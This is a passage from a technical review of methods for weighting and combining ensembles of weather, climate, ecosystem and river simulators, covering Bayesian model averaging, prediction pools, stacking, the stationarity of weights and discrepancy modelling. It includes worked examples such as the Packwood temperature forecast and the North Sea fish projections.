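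If the Packwood observation is later added to the calibration data, the expectation step, using the same assumed $\sigma$, gives ETA a share of 0.50, GEM 0.41, NGM 0.06, AVN 0.02 and NOGAPS 0.01. NGM came within 0.2 degrees of the observation, closer than any other run, but its share is small because its current weight is 0.03.

The last column of the table shows the weights that the Gaussian formula gives for the same corrected errors, assuming 25 independent cases and a $\sigma$ of 3.11 degrees, the RMSE of the best run. The actual calibration data covered stations all over the Pacific Northwest. If 1,000 cases were treated as independent, the formula would give AVN more than 0.999999 of the weight.

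The two columns differ most for NGM and GEM, even with 25 cases. NGM had the third-lowest error but the lowest fitted mixture weight, while GEM was less accurate but got eight times NGM's weight. Raftery and colleagues attribute this to correlations between the runs. NGM's forecasts correlate at 0.95 with AVN's and 0.98 with ETA's, and all three start from analyses by the same American forecasting centre. When NGM is close to the observation, ETA usually is too, and ETA is slightly more accurate on average, so NGM adds little. GEM starts from a Canadian analysis and correlates at only 0.89 to 0.91 with the other runs, so it is more often close to the observation when they are not.

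A low fitted mixture weight therefore doesn't mean that a simulator is bad. NGM's weight averaged under 0.04 over the whole evaluation, and leaving it out changed the combined forecast's RMSE only from 2.94 to 2.93 degrees. The university dropped NGM from the ensemble in August 2000. If ETA had been missing instead, NGM would probably have received much of its weight.

### What the fit achieved

The raw ensemble's range contained only 28.7% of the observed temperatures, while the 66.7% and 90% BMA intervals contained 66.9% and 90.0%. The raw range was 2.5 degrees wide on average, and the BMA intervals were 5.3 and 9.6 degrees wide. Intervals based only on the historical distribution of temperatures had to be 17.2 and 28.3 degrees wide to reach the same coverage. Results for sea-level pressure were similar, with BMA coverage of 65.4% and 90.4%.

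The match to 90.0% somewhat overstates how well the method performs, since Raftery and colleagues chose the 25-day calibration period partly because coverage reached 90.0% at that length on the same evaluation data. It is also unclear how much the weights contributed. Much of the gain in coverage must come from $\sigma$, which the raw range leaves out. The mean of the BMA forecast had an RMSE of 2.94 degrees, against 3.01 for the best single run after correction and 3.18 for the plain ensemble mean, which used uncorrected forecasts. A fair comparison would use an equally weighted mixture of the corrected runs with its own fitted $\sigma$, but Raftery and colleagues did not include one.

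In tests with simulated ensembles, when the runs carried no information about the weather, the slopes $b_k$ fell close to zero and the forecast reverted to the historical distribution, as it should. When the raw ensemble already had the right spread, BMA made the forecast slightly too wide, and the 66.7% interval covered 71.7% of cases.

### Averaging densities or averaging outputs

Grusdt and colleagues distinguish "individual performance weighting", which scores each model separately, from "ensemble performance weighting", which scores the combination. They note that climate scientists often call the second kind BMA, following the 2005 weather work. But the version they study, which is common in climate research, differs from the 2005 method too. It averages the simulators' outputs first and then compares that single average with the observations:

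$$y_i = \sum_k w_k f_k(x_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

This gives one bell curve around a weighted mean, while the 2005 method gives a weighted sum of several bell curves.

Suppose that the warm and cold simulators from the previous section have uncorrected biases of 1.0 and −1.1 degrees, that the record is long, and that $\sigma$ and the measurement noise are both 1 degree. Fitting the weighted mean gives weights of 0.52 and 0.48, which remove the bias, and the forecast has the correct standard deviation of 1 degree. Fitting the mixture gives weights of about 0.54 and 0.46. The bias is then only 0.03 degrees, but the standard deviation is about 1.4 degrees because the gap between the simulators adds to the mixture's variance.

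When simulators have steady errors in opposite directions, the weighted mean is the better description. At Packwood the mixture looks better, because a single curve around 288.4 K would have peaked halfway between two competing forecasts, and the disagreement between the runs reflected real uncertainty about that day's weather.

### Duplicated models

Near-copies distort likelihood weights, as in the earlier example where nine nearly identical models out of ten received 90% of the weight. Fitting the weights to the combined forecast largely avoids this. If two simulators give the same density $g$, their contribution to the mixture is $w_1 g + w_2 g = (w_1 + w_2)\,g$. The data determine only the sum, so adding a copy splits one weight in two and leaves the forecast unchanged.

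Grusdt and colleagues tested the same property for weighted means, using maps of average temperature from 1980 to 2014. They combined one copy of a first model with between one and ten copies of a second. In one test, each model was perfect in one hemisphere and noisy in the other. In another, both had independent noise everywhere. The third test used two real climate models with nearly equal errors. When the researchers scored each model individually, the first model's weight fell as $1/N$, where $N$ is the total number of models, counting copies. With ten copies of the second model, the first model got a weight of 0.09 and the copies shared 0.91. When they scored the ensemble as a whole, the first model's weight stayed the same however many copies they added.

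The method detects similar output, whether or not it results from copying. Two research groups might represent clouds in quite different ways and still get the same temperatures, which most people would count as independent support for the result. Grusdt and colleagues concede that neither kind of weighting accounts for this.

In their calculation, copies can also regain influence through the prior on the weights. They use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for sets of numbers that sum to one, and treat all models alike. With ten copies and one other model, this prior gives the copies an expected total weight of 10/11 before any observations. The tests used whole maps of temperature, which provided enough data to outweigh the prior. With only a handful of observations, the copies would probably get too much weight again.

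### Uncertainty that shrinks by averaging

The Dirichlet prior has a parameter $\alpha$. Large values favour nearly equal weights, and values near zero favour giving almost everything to one model. Every value of $\alpha$ gives each of $N$ models an expected weight of $1/N$, so the choice can look harmless, but it strongly affects how uncertain the weighted mean appears. If the models' outputs have standard deviation $S$, the prior gives their weighted mean a standard deviation of

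$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{N\alpha + 1}}.$$

For 38 models and $\alpha = 1$, this standard deviation is $0.16\,S$. Averaging removes five-sixths of the ensemble's spread before any observations are used, because averages of many numbers vary less than the numbers themselves. With $\alpha = 1/N$, the standard deviation is $0.71\,S$.

Grusdt and colleagues found this effect in projections of global warming to 2100 from 38 climate models. They set the weights by comparing the models' climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, with an independent estimate. With $\alpha = 1$, the 90% range of the weighted projection was almost the same with or without that estimate, so the narrow range came from the prior. With $\alpha = 1/N$, the unweighted range was still 1.36 times as wide on average as the range under the prior alone, close to the factor of 1.41 that the formula implies.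 They recommend $\alpha = 1/N$ and ask researchers to publish the projection under the prior weights beside the final one, so readers can see how much of the narrowing the data produced.

Publishing both would help, but a narrow range for a weighted mean can mislead even when it comes from the data. The range describes uncertainty about the weights, so it shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate, however much the simulators disagree about the future. A mixture keeps that disagreement in the forecast, which is why Grusdt and colleagues suggest that mixtures may represent the ensemble's uncertainty better.

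They also found that the results depend on whether an analyst fits several variables together or separately. In a toy example with two models, temperature favoured the first and air pressure the second. Fitting both variables together gave weights of 0.79 and 0.21, with a total error of 0.21. Fitting them separately and averaging the results gave weights of 0.60 and 0.40, with a total error of 0.23.

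### Prediction pools

Economists arrived at nearly the same calculation while trying to avoid assuming that one model is true. In a linear prediction pool, an idea that dates back at least to 1961, the forecast is a weighted sum of the models' predictive densities. Geweke and Amisano, in *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, choose the weights that maximise the pool's past log score, which is the sum of the log densities it assigned to the observed outcomes. This is the function $\ell$ from the 2005 method, except that each density is a forecast its model made before the observation arrived, so tuning to the same data cannot inflate the score.

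If one model is true, its pool weight tends to one. If all are false, several usually keep positive weights in the long run, while likelihood weights still go to a single model. Geweke and Amisano illustrate this with two fixed forecasts for the same random quantity. The first is good most of the time but gives values below 3 a probability under 0.001, although they occur about 5% of the time. The second is much worse overall but allows for such values. After 100 observations, BMA typically gives the second forecast a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-17}$. The best pool gives it 0.092, which raises the expected log score from −269.1 for the first forecast alone to −230.3. This is most of the possible gain, since the true distribution would score −225.3.

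They then pooled three models of the American economy that forecast seven quantities, including output and inflation, one quarter ahead from 1966 to 2010. By the end, BMA gave all but about $6 \times 10^{-7}$ of the weight to one of them, a dynamic factor model, which summarises many economic series by a few common movements. That model's average log score was −6.107 per quarter, compared with −5.801 for the best pool, so the density it assigned to the actual outcome was typically about 74% of the pool's.

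Geweke and Amisano chose the best pool's weights with hindsight, using the same quarters on which they scored it. This hardly matters here, because a pool with equal weights scored −5.803. The advantage came from including all three models in the forecast, and the exact weights made little difference.

### Stacking

Stacking applies the same idea to models that still need fitting. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, leave out each observation in turn, fit every model to the rest, and record the density that the model gives the missing value. The stacking weights maximise

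$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k),$$

where $y_{-i}$ means all the observations except the $i$-th. A flexible model can't earn weight by fitting noise, because it never sees the value on which it is scored. Fitting every model $n$ times would be slow, so they approximate the left-out forecasts from a single fit. They call BMA flawed when the true process is not among the candidates, and recommend stacking instead on the basis of simulations and real data. For simulators with persistent errors, leaving out one day at a time is too lenient, since the days on either side carry nearly the same error. Leaving out whole blocks of days is a fairer test.

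Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, praises stacking but points out that a weighted sum of densities cannot reproduce a true distribution that arises in some other way. For example, the warm simulator's curve is centred 1.0 degree too high and the cold simulator's 1.1 degrees too low, and no mixture of the two equals the single correct curve between them.

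Stacking also needs enough data to estimate its weights. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (Vassend, 2026) compared stacking with a method that scores each model separately and makes its weight proportional to the exponential of its score. In simulated regressions with 10 to 200 observations, stacking was clearly worse for the smallest samples and better for the larger ones. These results are only indirect evidence about BMA, whose likelihood weights have the same form as the other method's but use marginal likelihoods instead of cross-validated scores.

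Stacking had the better log score on eight of twelve real data sets. Separate scoring did better on the two smallest, with 65 and 99 observations, and on two of medium size. Stacking's largest advantage was on the largest data set, with 30,161 observations. Vassend's method fits the combination but penalises weights that favour models prone to overfitting, and it matched or beat all the other methods on nine of the twelve. Annual climate and seasonal flood records are often no longer than the smallest of these data sets, so the small-sample results are probably the relevant ones for them.

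### The dispute over overfitting

Weather forecasters had already argued about the small-sample problem in 2007. Wilson, Beauregard and colleagues, in *Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System*, applied the 2005 method to 16 forecasts from eight variants of each of two simulators. The Washington work had pooled stations across a region, but the Canadian team fitted the weights separately at each of 21 stations, so 40 days of data had to determine 16 weights and $\sigma$.

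BMA improved the forecasts, but the weights looked strange. Up to 75% of them were very small, and in some cases one member had nearly all the weight. The weights could change a lot from one day to the next, although only one case in 40 had changed. The members' weights were about equal when averaged over all stations and the whole year.

Hamill (2007) replied in a published comment that this was overfitting. He tested the idea on 14 forecasts from one simulator that differed only in small disturbances to their starting conditions, so no member should have been better than another and the correct weights were equal. With 40 days of data, EM still produced very unequal weights. As he ran the algorithm closer to convergence, it fit the calibration data better and new data worse. On a skill scale where 0 is the historical distribution and 1 is a perfect forecast, the fitted weights scored 0.35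 and equal weights 0.38. With 22 years of data, both scored 0.41.

Wilson and colleagues replied that their members came from different simulators, so there was no reason to weight them equally. They also argued that Hamill's upper-air temperatures persist from day to day more than surface readings do, so his 40 days held less information than theirs. They then reran their own forecasts in three ways. Equal weights gave slightly worse results than the original method for the first four days ahead. Stopping EM early gave slightly better ones. The best version used only four distinct weights, one for each simulator, shared by its eight variants, and one for each of two additional forecasts. It reduced the CRPS by 2% to 4% at every range.

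Wilson and colleagues concluded that there was slight overfitting, and defended the original version because its 90% intervals were the narrowest. That defence is weak, since their first paper had found the BMA forecasts still somewhat too narrow. The two sides disagree less about the size of the overfitting than the tone of their exchange suggests. Hamill's drop from 0.38 to 0.35 corresponds to about 5% more error, which is close to the 2% to 4% that the Canadian team gained by sharing weights. Both results favour giving separate weights only to simulators that really differ, at least when the record is short.

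EM also returns a single set of weights with no margin of error, so a user can't see when the data barely determine them. Some hydrologists therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, which draws many sets of weights in proportion to how well each explains the data. Sampling and EM perform about equally well for 48-hour temperature forecasts and for river flows from several models, so the main benefit of sampling is that it shows how uncertain the weights are. *Improving Bayesian Model Averaging for Ensemble Flood Modeling* argues that flood modellers have neglected this uncertainty for decades by relying on EM's fixed values.

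### Weather forecasting in 2025 and 2026

*Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks* (2026) builds on the 2005 method to predict power failures, and takes its point forecast from the averaged distribution instead of averaging the models' point forecasts. The paper also mentions the beta-transformed pool, which adjusts a mixture's probabilities and may modestly improve calibration.

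Recent papers, though, more often use a competing method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), as a baseline for correcting weather ensembles. EMOS also dates from 2005 and fits a single distribution whose centre and width depend on the ensemble, typically through its mean and standard deviation. At Packwood it would have produced one peak instead of two. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025) presents a data set of operational forecasts and uses EMOS, along with an extension that has more predictors, for its worked example on wind gusts. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses EMOS as a baseline for ensembles from two AI systems, GenCast and AIFS-ENS, and from NeuralGCM, which combines AI with a conventional simulator.

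One reason for the change may be that many ensembles now consist of interchangeable runs. GenCast produces more than 50 forecasts by feeding different random noise to one model, so no run corresponds to a particular run in earlier ensembles, and runs can't be given individual weights based on past performance. The 2005 method can handle such ensembles by making the weights equal, but then only the bias correction and $\sigma$ are left to fit.

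Machine learning has in turn outperformed EMOS on some tasks. In *A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing* (2025), neural networks consistently beat every version of EMOS at forecasting solar radiation. The ranking is less clear for temperature. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) compares several methods with a neural-network baseline. With the smaller set of predictors, one version of EMOS had 13.4% less error than the baseline at observed locations and 3.7% more at unobserved ones. The paper also tests linear pools of EMOS and machine-learning forecasts, to see whether each contains information that the other lacks.

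## What the stationarity assumption says

Likelihood weights and fitted mixture weights both describe the calibration period, but the forecast is about another period. To connect the two, write $C_i$ for the event that simulator $i$ is the adequate one in the calibration period, and $V_j$ for the event that simulator $j$ is the adequate one in the period being forecast. The law of total probability gives

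$$P(V_j \mid D) = \sum_{i} P(V_j \mid C_i, D)\,P(C_i \mid D).$$

The likelihood weights are the probabilities $P(C_i \mid D)$, but a forecaster should weight simulator $j$'s forecast by $P(V_j \mid D)$. Standard BMA makes the two sets of probabilities equal by setting $P(V_j \mid C_i, D)$ to 1 when $i = j$ and to 0 otherwise. This assumption is easy to miss because the usual mixture formula uses one symbol, $M_k$, for both events. Olson and colleagues state it explicitly in their 2018 paper, calling it "stationarity of model weights" and describing it as a standard assumption of BMA.

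### How much persistence matters

In the temperature example, 30 observations gave the two simulators weights of 0.96 and 0.04. Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator that was adequate for those observations has a 0.8 probability of remaining adequate in the forecast period, and that otherwise the other simulator is adequate instead. The first simulator's forecast weight is then 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.04, or about 0.78. If the probability of remaining adequate were 0.5, each simulator's forecast weight would be 0.5 regardless of the past observations. If it were below 0.5, a better fit to past observations would lower a simulator's forecast weight.

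For $K$ simulators with persistence probability $s$, and the remaining probability shared equally among the others, the sum simplifies to

$$P(V_j \mid D) - \frac{1}{K} = \lambda\left(P(C_j \mid D) - \frac{1}{K}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{Ks - 1}{K - 1}.$$

Imperfect persistence therefore pulls every weight towards $1/K$. With ten simulators and $s = 0.8$, each weight keeps 78% of its distance from 0.1.

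More calibration data cannot undo this. With $s = 0.8$, increasing the number of observations from 30 to 300 raises the first simulator's likelihood weight to almost exactly 1, but raises its forecast weight only from 0.78 to 0.80. Much of the earlier problem with extreme weights also matters less, because treating persistent errors as independent cuts the second simulator's forecast weight only from 0.22 to 0.20.

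$D$ comes entirely from the calibration period, so it doesn't determine $s$. Estimating $s$ would require many pairs of periods that show whether the leading simulator kept its lead. Some methods, such as Markov switching, estimate the chance of a change from a long record. Weather forecasters get a new pair every day, but no pair ending in the 2090s is available yet.

Standard BMA also leaves out the possibility that no simulator is adequate in the forecast period. An analyst could give that possibility a probability of, say, 0.1. The simulators' weights would then sum to 0.9, and the analyst would have to specify a forecast distribution for the remaining 0.1 without using the simulators.

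Using fitted mixture weights for prediction requires a different kind of stationarity, because the 2005 weather method allows a different simulator to be best in each case. A simulator that was best in 38% of past cases must be best in about 38% of future ones, and the bias corrections and $\sigma$ must still apply. The Washington forecasts extended only 48 hours ahead, so these conditions had to hold for just a few more days.

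### The climate, the errors and the ranking

"Stationary" can refer to the system's own statistics, to each simulator's error distribution, or to the ranking of the simulators. Climate scientists know that the system's statistics are changing. Rougier and Goldstein (2014), in *Climate simulators and climate projections*, call it indefensible to treat the years 1980 to 2039 as exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to what one expects. Some earlier weighting methods did assume a fixed distribution for the system. Olson and colleagues instead allowed a curved trend, but still assumed that weights based on past data apply to the future.

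An invented example shows how these can differ. The table gives the true average summer temperature in a region and the outputs of two simulators for the calibration period and three possible futures.

| Period | Truth (°C) | Simulator A (°C) | Simulator B (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration period | 20.0 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| Warmer, same errors | 24.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Warmer, larger errors | 24.0 | 25.5 | 27.0 |
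| Same temperature, new errors | 20.0 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

If the region warms by 4 degrees and the errors stay the same, A is still the better simulator. If the errors triple, A is still better, and a forecaster who took $\sigma$ from the calibration period would rank the simulators correctly but give intervals that are much too narrow. In the last row, the temperature is back at 20 degrees and the ranking has reversed. This could happen if greenhouse gases warmed the region by 2 degrees while extra pollution cooled it by 2, and A included only the warming.

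Constant errors are sufficient but not necessary for a constant ranking. BMA usually needs the errors themselves to be constant, because it also uses past errors to set the width of the distribution around each simulator's output.

*On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle, 2019) describes constant bias as an alternative to assuming that past skill implies future skill. A forecaster who assumes constant bias can subtract each simulator's past bias and then treat the simulators equally. This gives the correct 24 degrees from both simulators in the row with the same errors, and 25 and 26 degrees in the row with larger errors.

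### Carry-over and overfitting

A bad forecast does not by itself show that carry-over failed. The leading simulator may never have been the best one, and may have received its weight by matching noise in a short record. The error is then in $P(C_i \mid D)$, and a longer record from the same conditions would tend to correct it. If the simulator was the best in the calibration period and later stopped being so, a longer calibration record only makes the forecaster more confident in it.

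Suppose noise puts the wrong one of two simulators in the lead 10% of the time, and adequacy persists with probability 0.8. The leader is then adequate in the forecast period with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. An infinitely long calibration record would raise this only to 0.80, because there would still be a 0.20 probability that adequacy does not persist.

An analyst can separate the two problems by holding out two sets of observations, one from conditions like those of the calibration period and one from different conditions. Overfitted weights will forecast both sets badly. If the weights forecast the first set well and the second badly, they do not carry over to new conditions. Hydrologists make this comparison by splitting river records into contrasting periods.

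Analysts can also overfit an ensemble to the quantity they choose. In *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, published by the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, Herger and colleagues report that optimising a climate ensemble for one variable worsened its estimates of others and made its uncertainty ranges too narrow. Optimising for several variables separately and merging the results improved both the estimates and the ranges.

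### How a good record can mislead

Two errors in a simulator can cancel in the past and stop cancelling later. Suppose warming equals a simulator's sensitivity multiplied by net heating, which is heating from greenhouse gases minus cooling from pollution particles, both in watts per square metre. Simulator A warms by 1 degree per unit of net heating, and has 2.5 units of greenhouse heating and 1.5 of cooling. Simulator B warms by half a degree per unit, and has the same greenhouse heating but only 0.5 units of cooling. Both give 1 degree of past warming. If greenhouse heating later doubles to 5 units and the pollution disappears, A gives 5 degrees of warming and B gives 2.5.

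A record of past warming alone can't distinguish simulators A and B. If their weights differ, the difference must come from something else, such as how well each reproduces year-to-year fluctuations, and that may have little bearing on which will be right about the future.

This kind of compensation is a known problem in climate modelling. Rowlands and colleagues, in a 2012 paper quoted in Science of Doom's *Natural Variability and Chaos* (2014), mention compensation between sensitivity and pollution particles, and between feedbacks on reflected sunlight and on outgoing heat. They say such problems make it harder to interpret an ensemble's spread as a measure of uncertainty. In an earlier report, the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had used expert judgement to set its likely range of warming by 2100, from 40% below the ensemble mean to 60% above it.

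A simulator can also lack a process that was inactive during the calibration period. A river simulator with no flood plain can match every flood that stayed within the banks, so the omission does not lower its likelihood. BIC would even favour it over a simulator that includes the flood plain, because BIC penalises the extra parameters although they affected none of the observations.

Sometimes the error changes gradually. Sea ice reflects sunlight, so losing it adds to Arctic warming. A simulator that starts too cold has too much ice to lose and tends to warm too fast, so its past bias is a poor guide to its future bias. Sansom and colleagues estimated the relationship between past temperature and future warming across the simulators and used it to correct projections for the end of the century. The correction lowered the projected temperature by more than 2 degrees in some regions. Instead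 of assuming constant bias, they assumed that the same relationship holds in the real Arctic, which they defend by pointing to the well-understood physics of ice.

Climate modellers have tuned uncertain parameters since the early days of coupled atmosphere-ocean models, according to Mauritsen et al. (2012), quoted in Science of Doom's *Models On and Off the Catwalk* (2014). This tuning also causes problems, because a tuned constant can stand in for something that varies. If a modeller sets a river simulator's evaporation rate to suit the vegetation of 1960 to 1990, the simulator will receive a high weight for those years but lose accuracy when the vegetation changes.

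A change in the mix of conditions can reverse the ranking even if every simulator performs as before under each condition. Suppose simulator A has an RMSE of 0.9 degrees on ordinary days and 2.0 on very hot ones, while B has an RMSE of 1.0 on both. If 5% of days are very hot, the mean squared errors are 0.97 for A and 1.00 for B. With 1,000 independent observations and $\sigma$ of 1 degree, the Gaussian formula gives B a weight of about 2 in $10^7$. But B becomes the better simulator once more than about 6% of days are very hot. At 20%, A's mean squared error is 1.45 and B's is still 1.00.

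### Adequacy for a purpose

In the example, whether A or B is adequate depends on which days someone wants to forecast. In *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues more generally that a good fit between a climate model and observations may confirm a hypothesis about the model's adequacy for a particular purpose, but does not confirm the model itself. The abstract of her later talk, *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models* (2017), describes all model evaluation as investigating hypotheses about models.

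On this view, $C_i$ and $V_i$ are different hypotheses about the same simulator. $C_i$ might be that it is adequate for reproducing daily temperatures from 1980 to 2010, and $V_i$ that it is adequate for projecting average warming by 2090. Evidence for $C_i$ supports $V_i$ only if we have some reason to think that the same parts of the simulator matter for both. A change of quantity can matter as much as the passage of time. The crop models in the earlier section ranked differently for leaf area than for evapotranspiration, even within one field.

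Parker, in *Climate Science* (2024), contrasts this approach with a "mirror view", in which a model is better the more accurately and completely it represents the system overall. Some of the models behind the IPCC's 2021 report showed the weakness of this view. They did well on the usual measures of past performance, and climate scientists considered them an improvement on the previous generation, but they projected much more warming than was plausible given theory, past observations and earlier models. Parker explains that an average over many variables, or over a long period, can partly hide poor performance in particular periods or conditions. A likelihood computed from a whole record can hide it in the same way.

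Researchers then tested how global temperature in these "hot models" responds to greenhouse gases, which was the quantity that mattered. One test compared simulated and observed trends from 1981 to 2017, when greenhouse gases changed a lot and other influences changed little. Many of the hot models matched the observed trends poorly. Observations from such a period can distinguish the two simulators with cancelling errors, because if greenhouse heating rises by 1 watt while pollution stays level, A warms by 1 degree and B by half a degree.

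A test like this still depends on carry-over, since the response to greenhouse gases could change later in the century. But there is a physical argument for expecting that response to persist, and a similar argument is much harder to make for an overall score. Parker acknowledges that choosing a test is difficult, because several reasonable measures of performance can rank different models as best.

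### Requiring adequacy in both periods

Olson, An and colleagues (2019), in *A novel method to test non-exclusive hypotheses applied to Arctic ice projections*, put the future into the definition of an adequate simulator. They asked how much the world must warm, compared with the late nineteenth century, before the Arctic loses nearly all its September sea ice, which they define as an extent below 1 million square kilometres. They used 31 climate models and observations from 1979 to 2017. For each model, the hypothesis $H_i$ has three conditions:

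$$|\mu_i - \mu_o| \le \Delta_\mu, \qquad |u_i - u_o| \le \Delta_u, \qquad |z_i - z| \le \Delta_z.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the model's mean September ice extent, $u_i$ is the change in its ice extent per degree of global warming, and $z_i$ is the warming at which its ice disappears. The subscript $o$ marks the observed values, and $z$ is the unknown true warming at which the ice will disappear. The method treats the tolerances $\Delta$ as uncertain too, because fixed tolerances gave a flat forecast distribution with sharp edges.

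Several models can meet these conditions at once, so the hypotheses are not exclusive. The paper gives the example of two closely related models from the same French institute. A climate scientist who learned that one was adequate would think the other more likely to be adequate as well, whereas BMA would require its probability to drop to zero. The formula for hypotheses that can overlap is

$$\begin{aligned} p(z \mid D) ={}& \sum_i p(z \mid H_i, D)\,P(H_i \mid D) \\ &- \sum_{i<j} p(z \mid H_i \cap H_j, D)\,P(H_i \cap H_j \mid D) + \cdots \end{aligned}$$

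The sum continues with groups of three, four and so on, adding the terms for odd-sized groups and subtracting those for even-sized ones. Suppose there are only two models, each adequate with probability 0.7, and both adequate with probability 0.4. The sum is then 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1. Standard BMA leaves out the subtraction and rescales the weights to 0.5 each. This double-counts the cases in which both models are adequate, giving them 57% of the probability instead of 40%.

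With 31 models there are about 2.1 billion combinations, so Olson and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample possible values of $z$, the ice extents and the tolerances. For each sample they record which models meet all three conditions. To set the scale of the tolerances, they treat each model in turn as the real world and choose a scale at which 90% intervals from the other models have about 90% coverage.

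When they judged the models' present performance only by mean ice extent, more than one model was adequate in about 60% of the samples. Ignoring this overlap put too much of the forecast's probability between 2 and 2.5 degrees and too little on higher values. When they added the loss of ice per degree, exactly one model was adequate in most samples, and correcting for the overlap made little difference. They suggest that ordinary BMA might be reasonable if the analyst judges the models on many quantities, but they did not test this.

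Averaged over five versions of the analysis, the estimated warming at which the ice disappears was 2.54 degrees, with a 90% interval from 1.49 to 3.83. The estimates differed a lot between versions. With one set of ice observations, the mean was 2.21 degrees when all the recent decline was attributed to human activity, and 3.12 when 40% of it was assumed to be natural. The observed decline itself may not carry over to the future, because a natural fluctuation that sped up the loss of ice before 2017 need not continue.

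Nobody can observe $z$, so requiring a simulator to be close to the future does not test whether its adequacy will last. The method can proceed only because it excludes every case in which no model meets all three conditions, so the forecast must lie near the future output of some model that also matches the present. This is weaker than BMA's assumption that a single adequate simulator stays adequate, but it still rules out a future in which all the models that match the present turn out wrong. Olson and colleagues ask how probable such a future is, and know of no method for calculating it.

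The tests among the models cannot supply the answer either. Olson and colleagues (2018), who set their error scale in a similar way, warn that if the models share errors, the real errors may be larger than such tests indicate. They call any assumption about the error scale under new conditions inherently untestable.

### Modelling the discrepancy instead

Some statisticians assume that all the simulators are wrong and describe how, rather than asking which one is adequate. Richard Chandler developed this approach for climate in *Exploiting strength, discounting weakness* (2013), which combines the simulators with historical observations and prior knowledge and derives the weights from that calculation. In an earlier talk, *Rewarding strength, discounting weakness* (2010), he made the weights depend partly on how far the simulators collectively tend to depart from reality, and said that some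 subjective judgement is inevitable.

Spence, Blanchard and colleagues (2018), in *A general framework for combining ecosystem models*, adapted the idea to marine ecosystems. If $y(t)$ is the truth in year $t$ and $x_i(t)$ is simulator $i$'s best guess, their model is

$$x_i(t) = y(t) + \underbrace{\delta + \eta(t)}_{\text{shared}} + \underbrace{\gamma_i + z_i(t)}_{\text{individual}}.$$

All the simulators have the same shared discrepancy, and each has its own individual discrepancy. The terms $\delta$ and $\gamma_i$ are constant over time. The terms $\eta(t)$ and $z_i(t)$ vary around zero, and each year's value depends partly on the previous year's.

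The shared part prevents a large ensemble from understating the uncertainty. If the shared and individual discrepancies each have a standard deviation of 1 degree, the error in the average of $m$ simulators has standard deviation $\sqrt{1 + 1/m}$, which is 1.10 degrees for five simulators and 1.01 for fifty. Without the shared part, the standard deviations would be 0.45 and 0.14 degrees. Sansom and colleagues criticise methods without a shared part for implying that simply adding models makes the forecast more precise.

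The individual part allows a simulator to be useful even if it is far from the truth. Spence and colleagues describe simulators that are predictably wrong as more informative than those that are unpredictably wrong. Suppose one simulator always runs 2 degrees too warm, give or take 0.2, and another has no bias but misses by about 1 degree. A likelihood computed from the raw outputs would be higher for the unbiased simulator. But subtracting 2 degrees from the warm simulator's output makes it five times as accurate as the other.

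They applied the method to the North Sea to estimate what would have happened to fish near the seabed if all fishing had stopped in 2014. They used five simulators and trawl surveys dating from 1986. One simulator, mizer, followed common species such as cod and haddock reasonably well but did poorly on sole, so the combined forecast relied on it more for the common species than for sole. A single BMA weight for each simulator would not have allowed this. The probability that biomass would be higher in 2050 than in 2010 was 0.90 for the common species, 0.93 for sole and 0.55 for a group of poor cod and rays.

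The surveys contain no year without fishing, so they can't show how the discrepancy behaves once fishing stops. Spence and colleagues applied the same constant $\delta$ before and after 2014. They also assumed that the year-to-year changes die away as the simulated ecosystems settle down, and removed the direct link between one year's true biomass and the next because they were particularly uncertain about an unfished sea. The others formally elicited the prior distributions from one co-author, Julia Blanchard, so the probability of 0.90 is hers, updated with the simulators and the surveys. Someone who expected the shared discrepancy to change after 2014 could reach a different figure.

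The stationarity assumption now applies to the discrepancy instead of the ranking. If the simulator that runs 2 degrees too warm later runs 3 degrees too warm, subtracting 2 leaves it 1 degree too warm, with a stated uncertainty of only 0.2. Sansom and colleagues write that the variance of the future shared discrepancy "cannot be estimated from data", since there are no future observations. They set it to $\kappa^2$ times the variance among the simulators, and use the same $\kappa^2$ for the past and the future. Setting $\kappa$ to 1 treats the real Earth as though it were another climate model, and larger values allow for errors that all the models share. Even the past variance would be hard to estimate, because the shared discrepancy probably changes so slowly that measuring it would take an extremely long record.

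Experiments on the simulator can help with part of the problem. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* recommends varying parameters that users normally hold fixed, letting constants change over time, or adding small random disturbances as the simulator runs. An analyst can run these experiments under future conditions as well as past ones to see how much the simplifications matter in each. The analyst still has to judge separately any discrepancy that the experiments leave out, such as a process missing from the simulator.

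These judgements can be controversial. The UK's official 2009 climate projections allowed for structural error in the models, and *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models* argues that crucial assumptions behind the projections are untenable.

Modelling the discrepancy still has a practical advantage, because the analyst can make it larger for the forecast period. In the example with five simulators, raising the standard deviation of the shared discrepancy from 1 to 2 degrees raises the forecast's standard deviation from 1.10 to 2.05 degrees. The analyst can't use the calibration data to check whether this increase is enough, but readers can see the assumed value and dispute it.

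## River-flow models tested on contrasting periods

Many rivers have decades of daily flow measurements that include both wet and dry years. Hydrologists can therefore set weights in one climate and check the forecasts in another, without waiting for future data to test whether a simulator's adequacy carries over.

### Ordinary and differential split-sample tests

In an ordinary split-sample test, an analyst calibrates a simulator on one part of the record and compares its output with the other part. This exposes overfitting, but the two parts usually have a similar climate, so a simulator can pass the test and still fail in a drier climate.

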